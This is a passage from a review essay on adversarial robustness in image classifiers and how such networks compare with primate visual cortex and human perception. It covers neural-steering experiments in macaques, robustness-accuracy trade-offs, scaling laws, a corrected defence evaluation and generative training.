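Models also differ little in how accurately they predict brain responses. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which hundreds of models predicted responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another, despite large differences in design and training. Either these models have learned much the same thing, or prediction accuracy does not reveal how they differ.

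### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, supports the first possibility. They argue that as networks become larger and learn to do more, their representations grow more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. Their explanation is that few representations serve many tasks well, and that these few reflect the structure of the world that produced the data.

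Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks by comparing nearest neighbours. For each picture, they listed the ten others that each network places closest to it and calculated the fraction that the two lists share, so four shared pictures give a score of 0.4. Agreement between vision and language models was higher for more capable models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained.

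Later experiments designed for other purposes also bear on the hypothesis. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested on controversial pictures often disagreed with one another, and the larger ones were not reliably closer to people. The largest had about 200 million parameters, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that they were too small to have converged. Linsley's result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because it suggests that networks could converge on one another while moving away from the cortex.

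The nearest-neighbour score also compares only natural examples, which lie much farther apart than a photograph and its adversarial version. Two networks could have the same neighbours for every photograph and still respond quite differently to small changes in a photograph.

### Good predictions from the wrong features

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued for the second possibility, that the test is too weak. They said that most evidence that networks resemble the visual system comes from predicting responses to photographs, without varying one property while holding the others constant. Properties occur together in photographs, as when a face has both a certain outline and skin, hair or fur. If a neuron responds to the outline and a network to the fur, the network will predict the neuron's response well as long as the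 two occur together. Bowers and colleagues recommended controlled experiments that separate such properties, like the tests with conflicting shape and texture or with rearranged silhouettes.

The journal printed their article with many commentaries. In one, Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis. If one network fails a psychological test, that counts against that network, and researchers can build another. This is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss all networks because VGG-19 ignores overall shape. But it makes the choice of test more important, because a language that can express hundreds of hypotheses is useful only if experiments can reject most of them.

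Wichmann and Geirhos reach a similar position by distinguishing statistical models, which only have to predict the data, from mechanistic models, which have to get the causes right. They accept that prediction matters but warn that ranking models by one score turns science into "a spectator sport".

### Steering the response of a neuron

Prince and colleagues devised an experiment close to what Bowers asked for. They used each model to alter pictures in ways it predicted would raise or lower a site's response, then showed the altered pictures to the monkey. If the model relies on fur and the site on outlines, the model will alter the fur instead of the outlines.

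Researchers recorded from two macaques, in regions of inferior temporal (IT) cortex that respond strongly to faces. For each site, they used regression on responses to 800 photographs to fit two models, one based on an ordinary ResNet-50 and one on an adversarially trained version. The models were about equally accurate at predicting responses to new photographs. For the five most reliable sites in each animal, the researchers then used each model to make 11 versions of each of 10 photographs, with the predicted response rising in equal steps from low to high. Each monkey saw its images the next day.

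The correlation between the intended and the measured response averaged 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the ordinary one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second. On visual inspection, the robust model appeared to have altered the contours of faces, while the ordinary one had altered local texture such as hair and fur. The team also made controversial pictures, for which one model predicted a high response and the other a low one. For these, only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

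Ten sites in face regions are limited evidence. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported a larger experiment on five macaques, with recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4. It compared models built on ten networks, including vision transformers. All but AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but the pictures they produced looked very different. The adversarially trained networks, a ResNet and a transformer, consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Prince and colleagues released the full study in August 2026, and Reznik and colleagues cite it as showing the same advantage for adversarially trained networks.

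A model can predict well and steer badly for a simple mathematical reason, which Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, set out for linear regression. Suppose a site responds only to a coarse outline a, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A fine texture b varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Regression should give the weights (1, 0), but noise in the recordings leads it to (1, 3):

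$$\text{true response} = a, \qquad \text{model} = a + 3b$$

On photographs, the extra term contributes only about 0.03, so the model's predictions correlate with the true response at more than 0.999. But using the model to raise the response means following the direction in which its prediction rises fastest, which adds three units of texture for every unit of outline. A step of length 1 in this direction raises the prediction by 3.16 but the true response by only 0.32, a change that trial-to-trial variation can easily hide.

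The same example shows why models that cannot steer a neuron can still predict which pictures made by other models will succeed, another finding that Wang and colleagues set out to explain. If a better model changes only the outline, b does not change, so the incorrect weight of 3 does not affect the prediction.

The theory assumes that real neurons respond mainly to the directions in which photographs vary a lot. Where that holds, ordinary networks make steering difficult because they contain many fine patterns that the regression can wrongly rely on. Adversarial training makes a network less likely to keep those patterns. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports a consistent result. With ordinary networks, imperceptible changes to a picture sharply shifted the responses that the models predicted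 for three brain regions.

### Are neurons in the cortex stable?

The steering experiments use the brain to judge models. The same method can test the brain, because a good enough model of a neuron lets an attacker estimate which small change will affect it most. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, did this at 21 sites in the IT cortex of a macaque with two implanted arrays of electrodes. They defined the sensitivity of site i to changes of Euclidean length up to ε as

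$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big],$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst change within the budget moves the response by as much as photographs typically differ.

The team started with a model based on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each day they used it to attack photographs, showed the monkey the original and altered versions, and retrained the model overnight on the responses. The attacks improved steadily over six days. At ε = 1, the changes had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second.

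An ε of 1 is a smaller change than turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of 1.73. When Guo and colleagues briefly showed 50 people two pictures and asked whether they were identical, the participants detected changes this small 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the recording sites responded to these changes, and every site responded more as ε grew to 10.

For comparison, the team attacked single units in the layer just before the class scores of three networks. Responses of units in an ordinary ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their natural standard deviation. Responses at the IT sites changed about a tenth as much, which agrees with the usual view that biological vision is more stable. But responses of units in two adversarially trained networks changed slightly less than those at the IT sites. The true gap between the IT sites and these two networks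 could be larger, because the attack on the networks used exact gradients and the attack on the monkey used an approximate model.

Guo and colleagues also altered pictures from the category to which a site responded least, dogs in one case, to make the site respond strongly. On average, a change of length 4.0 was enough to raise the response to the level for the site's preferred category, and at the example site 2.5 was enough. At length 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for pictures from the preferred category. The altered pictures did not usually look like the preferred category.

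The perturbations in the 2013 attack on AlexNet also had an average length of about 2.5. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations with a length of about 3 shifted people's choices between two pictures by only about two percentage points. Parts of the visual cortex may therefore be unstable at distances where behaviour is nearly constant. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and suggest that either recognition is less robust than generally assumed or the brain corrects the errors by combining the responses of many neurons.

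Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that one would arise only if a few neurons carried an object's category, so that an error in one of them should make the animal misperceive the object. If the monkey still saw a dog, as they assume, the experiment shows that IT does not encode categories this way. They add that stable neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable system.

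A small calculation supports both points. Suppose an animal decides by averaging 100 neurons and changes its answer when the average moves by 0.5. An attack that shifts one neuron by 3 moves the average by 0.03, which is too little to change the answer. An attack that shifts every neuron by only 0.6 in the same direction does change it, although each neuron looks fairly stable. This is the same reasoning as in the linear account of adversarial examples, applied to neurons instead of pixels.

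The recordings are also limited because each electrode picks up signals from several nearby neurons at once, so Guo's results describe small clusters of neurons, all from one animal. The results rule out the idea that every stage of primate vision ignores small changes, but they do not show that the monkey's recognition was fragile, because the team did not have the monkey report what it saw.

### Writing a pattern into the cortex

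Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to shift the activity of a group of IT sites together in a chosen direction while leaving it otherwise unchanged. They ran six experiments on three macaques, typically with about ten sites in each. On one day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and used them to fit an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the sites. The next day they showed the macaques altered versions of new photographs.

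If Δ is the change in the responses of n sites and u is the chosen direction, with length 1, the intended and unintended effects are

$$\Delta\cdot u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot u)\,u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

Suppose the aim is to raise the response at the first of five sites, and the responses change by (4, 1, 1, 1, 1). The intended effect is 4 and the unintended effect is 1, a ratio of 4 to 1.

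In the main tests, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal activity. About 4 standard deviations cover nearly the site's whole natural range. The intended effect was 2.6 times the unintended effect for single pictures and 4.9 times when averaged over pictures, because the unintended effects differed in direction and partly cancelled. One site fired 54 to 294 spikes per second for ordinary photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The team also split the logo of their university, MIT, into 11 target patterns for six sites, and the recordings reproduced it recognisably.

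The model correctly predicted which directions would be easiest to reach, but it overestimated how far the responses would move. It also predicted that no single pattern would work when added to every photograph. Each photograph needed its own change, as we would expect if the relation between pixels and neural responses is far from linear.

This experiment is less informative about local stability than Guo's. Its budget of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations limits the predicted side effects on neurons, not the change to the picture. Gaziv and colleagues judged by eye that the changes were nearly imperceptible, but they did not test what monkeys or people perceived. They suggest that many states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If so, two pictures can look alike but produce very different responses in the cortex, which is the reverse of a model metamer. In their 2023 experiment on people,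 they allowed much larger changes, and people reported different animals.

### Away from ordinary photographs

A network that predicts the cortex's responses to photographs well may still predict them poorly when a picture is changed in an unusual way. Prince and colleagues' ordinary and robust ResNets matched the recordings about equally well on photographs, but only one of them still predicted the recordings well when the pictures were changed along the direction it had identified. A similarity score from ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence about adversarial examples, much weaker than a match that holds under targeted changes.

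Even with that better match, networks and people can give different answers. Adversarially trained networks steer IT activity well, but on Reznik's controversial pictures such networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. These results are compatible because a classifier's answer depends on both its features and how its last layer weighs them, so two systems with the same features can place the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck" differently. The networks, pictures and tasks also differed, and much of the evidence for steering IT came from sites that respond to faces.

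Connecting the two kinds of result would require recordings and choices from the same animal on the same altered pictures. According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier study attacked both neural responses and behaviour in monkeys, but it used changes with distances of 21.4 to 43, which people can easily see. Monkeys' judgements of pictures with changes below a distance of 10, where the neurons in Guo's experiment already respond strongly, would show whether later stages of the brain correct the disturbance or pass it on.

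## Training experiments

Most of the networks compared so far differ in several ways, such as architecture, size and training data, so it is rarely clear what makes one more human-like than another. A training experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest as constant as possible. A network usually improves at whatever it is trained to do, so the informative results come from tests it was not trained for.

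### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary photographs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training one network design with different perturbation budgets. The last two columns compare robust accuracy at the budget in each row.

| Budget per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
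|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

With ordinary training, the same design classified 92.20% of unaltered pictures correctly. When half of each training batch was left unaltered, ordinary accuracy at the largest budget rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. When training pictures were scarce, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the altered pictures worked like extra data. As the training set grew, adversarial training began to lower ordinary accuracy.

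Tsipras and colleagues explain the cost with a toy task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one bold value, which usually equals the label, and d faint values, which are only slightly related to it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

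Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single faint value matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 faint values has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.8% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 barely affects the bold value but can move the mean of the average to −0.03y, which makes a classifier that relies on the average almost always wrong.

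A cleverer combination of the two cues does not help. Consider an input whose bold value suggests +1 and whose faint values suggest −1. In ordinary data, this kind of conflict occurs in 5% of cases, and the faint values are right. Under attack it occurs in 95% of cases, and the bold value is right. The classifier cannot tell which situation it is in, so whatever it answers will be right in one and wrong in the other. If its error rate on ordinary data is δ, then

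$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the bold value gets 95% for both ordinary and robust accuracy. More training data would not change these limits, because they apply even to classifiers built by someone who knows the exact rule that generates the data.

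The theorem matters for vision only if photographs resemble the toy task. The gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured don't show whether they do, because samples from the toy task also look well separated. With the numbers above, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one value, which is over 60 times the attacker's budget. Tsipras and colleagues also question the appeal to human vision, because networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle patterns that people ignore.

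Later results suggest that much of the loss measured in 2018 was avoidable. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with 93.68% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Both figures are far above those in the last row of the table, and the ordinary accuracy is slightly above what Tsipras's design reached with ordinary training. The newer network was much larger and was trained on far more pictures, so the comparison does not show what caused the improvement. The best ordinary networks now score close to 100% on CIFAR-10, and the remaining gap of about six points could be an unavoidable loss of accuracy like the one in the toy task.

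### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues made images of the gradients that an attacker would use to alter a photograph. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the object. The researchers then attacked the networks, allowing much larger changes to the photographs than any used in training. The photographs altered to fool ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, but those altered to fool adversarially trained networks often looked like a different animal or object.

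They judged the pictures by eye and called the experiments exploratory, but Gaziv and colleagues' participants later confirmed the main observation.

A smaller experiment gives direct evidence that the features a network uses cause its robustness. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then trained a classifier without attacks, using only the most strongly correlated pixels, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, accuracy on unaltered images rose and robustness fell.

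Only the available features changed in this experiment, so they must have caused the change in robustness. The experiment is hard to repeat with deep networks because nobody can list their features and remove them one by one. When Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from photographs, networks trained on the altered photographs gained little protection against attacks of the usual size.

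### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether adversarial training fails on CIFAR-10 simply because nobody has done enough of it. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, which they made with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack,

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

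where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are.

The formula accurately predicted the loss of networks trained on datasets the team had left out of the fit. It also indicated that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same total computation, reached a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher. The 73.71% network came from following the formula with a larger compute budget.

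According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. This is nearly a billion times the computation used for their best network, so the estimate depends on a very long extrapolation from a single family of architectures and one training recipe. If the estimate is roughly right, giving existing methods more resources will not solve the problem at any realistic cost, contrary to what Christiano expected. A more efficient method might still solve it.

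### Pictures that changed class for people too

The predicted ceiling of 90% might reflect a weakness of the networks or a fault in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 named the object in each picture and said whether they were confident. On average, the people named about 64% correctly, and GPT-4 named 44% correctly.

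The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that at most one of the four observers had named the labelled object, and none with high confidence. In 39% of these, the network and most of the observers gave the same wrong answer. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to the observers. A test that counts such answers as errors penalises a network for agreeing with people, as it would for many of Gaziv's altered animals.

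Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. It also raises people's accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming they would have named every picture that the network got right. Invalid pictures therefore account for about 28% of the network's errors, but most of the gap between the network and people remains.

The human figure of 90.46% is very close to the ceiling that the formula predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for both figures. The match may be partly a coincidence. The three people misnamed more than a tenth of the same pictures before any alteration, so the attack did not cause all their errors. They saw the attacked versions first, which may have made the originals easier. The team acknowledges that 90.46% is not an estimate of human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network rather than the people.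 CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and an attack budget that can make a horse look like something else at that size may do much less to a large photograph.

Gaziv's comparison of ordinary and robust networks suggests that the number of invalid pictures also depends on the network under attack. As networks become more robust, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will probably be pictures that people would also label differently after the attack, so robust accuracy measured against the original labels will become a poorer measure of how far networks are from human vision.

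### A defence with readable gradients but little robustness

Adversarial training tends to produce both robustness and gradients that people can interpret. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that the two go together more generally, so a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. They tried to build such a model without adversarial training, taking ideas from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see most of a scene at low resolution.

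Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier receives four versions of each picture at once, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. It also takes predictions from many of the network's internal layers instead of only the last. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers often still represent a dog. Their CrossMax rule combines the layers' predictions so that a few fooled layers cannot determine the answer. After some rescaling, it gives each class one of its higher scores, such as the third highest, instead of the average. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that four layers score "car" 12, 0, 0 and 0, and "dog" 2, 2, 2 and 0. The averages are 3 and 1.5, so averaging gives "car". The third-highest scores are 0 and 2, so CrossMax gives "dog".

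They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, against RobustBench's standard set of attacks at 8/255. These accuracies were close to or above those of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on the classifier also produced changes that people could interpret, as the hypothesis predicts.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, concluded that the defense's robustness was overstated. The first version of their evaluation reported almost no robustness, but Fort found a mistake in it. The attack ran in several rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8/255 to changes from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution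 Self-Ensembles*, calculated that the changes could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, enough to overwhelm the picture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and repeated the evaluation with the correct limit.

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Corrected evaluation, designed for this defence | about 11% | about 14% |

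The corrected figures come from 100 test pictures per collection, so they could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claim. The defence hid its errors from the standard test more than it removed them. Its random alterations and its rule for combining layers made the gradient a poor guide to nearby errors, so the test, which relies on the gradient, found too few. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by modifying the classifier so that every picture definitely had an error within the budget. The original test found that error only 60% of the time.

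Fort was replying to the faulty first version, not the corrected one. He tested a stronger model than Zhang and colleagues did, kept changes within the limit, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This does not contradict their 14%, since the models differ, and both figures are well below the original 48%.

Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks should not count as errors. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes. The model had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with those labels. Two selected pictures cannot show how often people agree with the model's labels, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their altered pictures had changes that people could interpret. Bartoldson's study is much better evidence that people agree with the model's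 labels for some attacked pictures.

The episode undermines the proposed link between readable attacks and robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also showed interpretable changes but weak robustness. Following a classifier's gradient far enough may turn a photograph into a recognisable mountain, even if the classifier still makes errors in small regions all around the original photograph. Readable gradients are therefore useful evidence of which features a network responds to, but they cannot replace a search for its errors.

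### Learning what pictures look like

Golan and colleagues' experiments favoured some generative models, which learn what images are likely to look like as well as how to tell classes apart. Reznik and colleagues cite *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024), in which Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned text-to-image generators into classifiers. The classifiers had a human-like shape bias, were nearly as accurate as people on unfamiliar images, and made errors much like people's.

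Those generators also differ from ordinary classifiers in size, architecture and training data, so the result does not show that generative learning was the cause. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept all three the same and changed only the objective. They used a kind of network that learns the probability of a picture x and its label y together, which splits into two parts:

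$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

An ordinary classifier learns only the first part. The second is possible without any new machinery because a classifier's scores contain information that it normally ignores. If f_k(x) is the score for class k, then

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x) \propto \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Suppose the network gives one picture scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and gives another picture 7 and 6. It assigns both a 73% probability of being a cat, because that probability depends only on the difference between the scores. But it assigns the second picture itself a probability 148 times that of the first, because both its scores are 5 higher. The generative part of the training raises the probability of real photographs and lowers that of pictures the network generates.

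A parameter α controls the mixture, from 0 for purely discriminative training (learning only the labels) to 1 for purely generative training. The team trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six tests.

| Test | Most human-like setting of α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a photograph matter for recognition | about 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which of two distorted patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
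| Which distorted pictures people get wrong | between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Shape or texture when the two conflict | between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| How people's answers split on ambiguous pictures | 0.8 |

For the first test, participants had clicked on the regions of a photograph that they found informative. The team compared maps of these regions with maps of the regions that most affected each network's answer, using a scoring method from Fel and colleagues' 2022 work on bringing networks' recognition strategies closer to people's. At α = 0 the network's maps were scattered, and at 0.3 they centred on parts of the object that people also marked. For the last test, other researchers had trained networks directly on how people's answers split. Chang Ortega's networks saw neither kind of human data during training, so their closer match to people is a side effect of the changed objective. That makes it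 stronger evidence than an improvement on something they had been trained to match.

The gloss test shows why comparisons of learning methods should keep the architecture fixed. An earlier study had found that a generative model predicted people's judgements better than an ordinary classifier did, and attributed this to generative learning. When both methods used the same architecture, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and a network trained with an equal mixture of the two did better than both models from the earlier study.

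Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision needs a balance of the two objectives, since neither extreme was best on any test. That alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of the 11 settings are mixtures. If α had no effect and the results were independent noise, a mixture would still come first on all six tests about 30% of the time. A purely generative network also never learns the class names, so it is bound to do badly on tests that require naming. The useful comparison is between the mixtures and the purely discriminative network, and the most convincing evidence from it is that shape bias rose steadily with α to nearly 70%, still below the human figure of about 96%.

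The team could also raise shape bias without further training, by adjusting a test picture in small steps to increase the probability the network assigned to it. This weakened fine texture but kept the overall shape. It worked only for networks with α of at least 0.3 and had almost no effect at α = 0. Golan and colleagues' best model for colour photographs, a hybrid that adjusts its input before answering, may have benefited from the same process.

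Generative training may produce some of these gains simply by making a network rely less on fine detail, whether or not the network learns what whole objects look like. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which blurring an ordinary classifier's input images reproduced part of the apparent advantage of generative models in shape bias and agreement with people. The advantage also did not extend to odd-one-out judgements, where image generators agreed with people no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did.

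None of the six tests used an adversarial attack, so they do not show whether the mixtures closest to people were also more robust.

### Are more human-like networks more robust?

Some researchers have tried to make networks robust by copying the brain. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, describe one team that used recordings of brain activity to guide training and another that added a VOne block, a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. Both reported improved robustness. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven VOne networks from a larger comparison because RobustBench's standard attacks could not run on them properly. They suspect that the earlier work overestimated the networks' robustness, as happened with the multi-resolution defence. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the failure of the attacks to run properly does not show that these networks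 are weak.

They compared 118 other networks using scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and human behaviour or measure their performance on altered pictures. They also measured each network's robust accuracy at three perturbation limits and calculated how much of the variation in this accuracy the average benchmark scores could explain.

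| Average score | Share of variation in robust accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| Match with brain recordings | at most 13% |
| Match with human behaviour | 7.1% at the smallest budget, no reliable relation at the others |
| Performance on engineering tests, such as low contrast | at most 27% |

Even the largest of these, 27%, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5. Many of the individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. This may be because adversarial training, which raises robustness the most, can also make networks worse on random distortions, as Geirhos and colleagues found.

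A few benchmarks did correlate with robustness at every budget. They included how well a network predicts responses to textures in V1 and V2, the first two areas of the visual cortex, and how often it follows shape when shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues describe all of these as measures of sensitivity to texture. This is confusing because a high shape bias means that texture has less influence on the answer. The two findings are compatible, since a network's early layers can respond to texture as the brain does while its final answer depends on shape.

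With 106 benchmarks, some strong correlations would appear by chance. The link with shape bias has independent support, however, because adversarial training raised shape bias in Geirhos's controlled comparison. The perturbation budgets were also small, at most 1/255, compared with the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose them because larger budgets would have left many of the networks with similar scores near zero. The correlations therefore partly describe differences between networks that would all fail a standard test.

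The 17 highly robust classifiers tested on controversial pictures are at the other end of the range. Their robust accuracy did not predict their agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues infer that we should not expect higher RobustBench scores alone to make networks more human-like. However, a moderate relation could easily go undetected in a sample of 17 similar networks, and the networks differed in training method and data as well as robustness. A firmer answer would require training one architecture on the same pictures at a series of budgets and having people judge controversial pictures made for each version.
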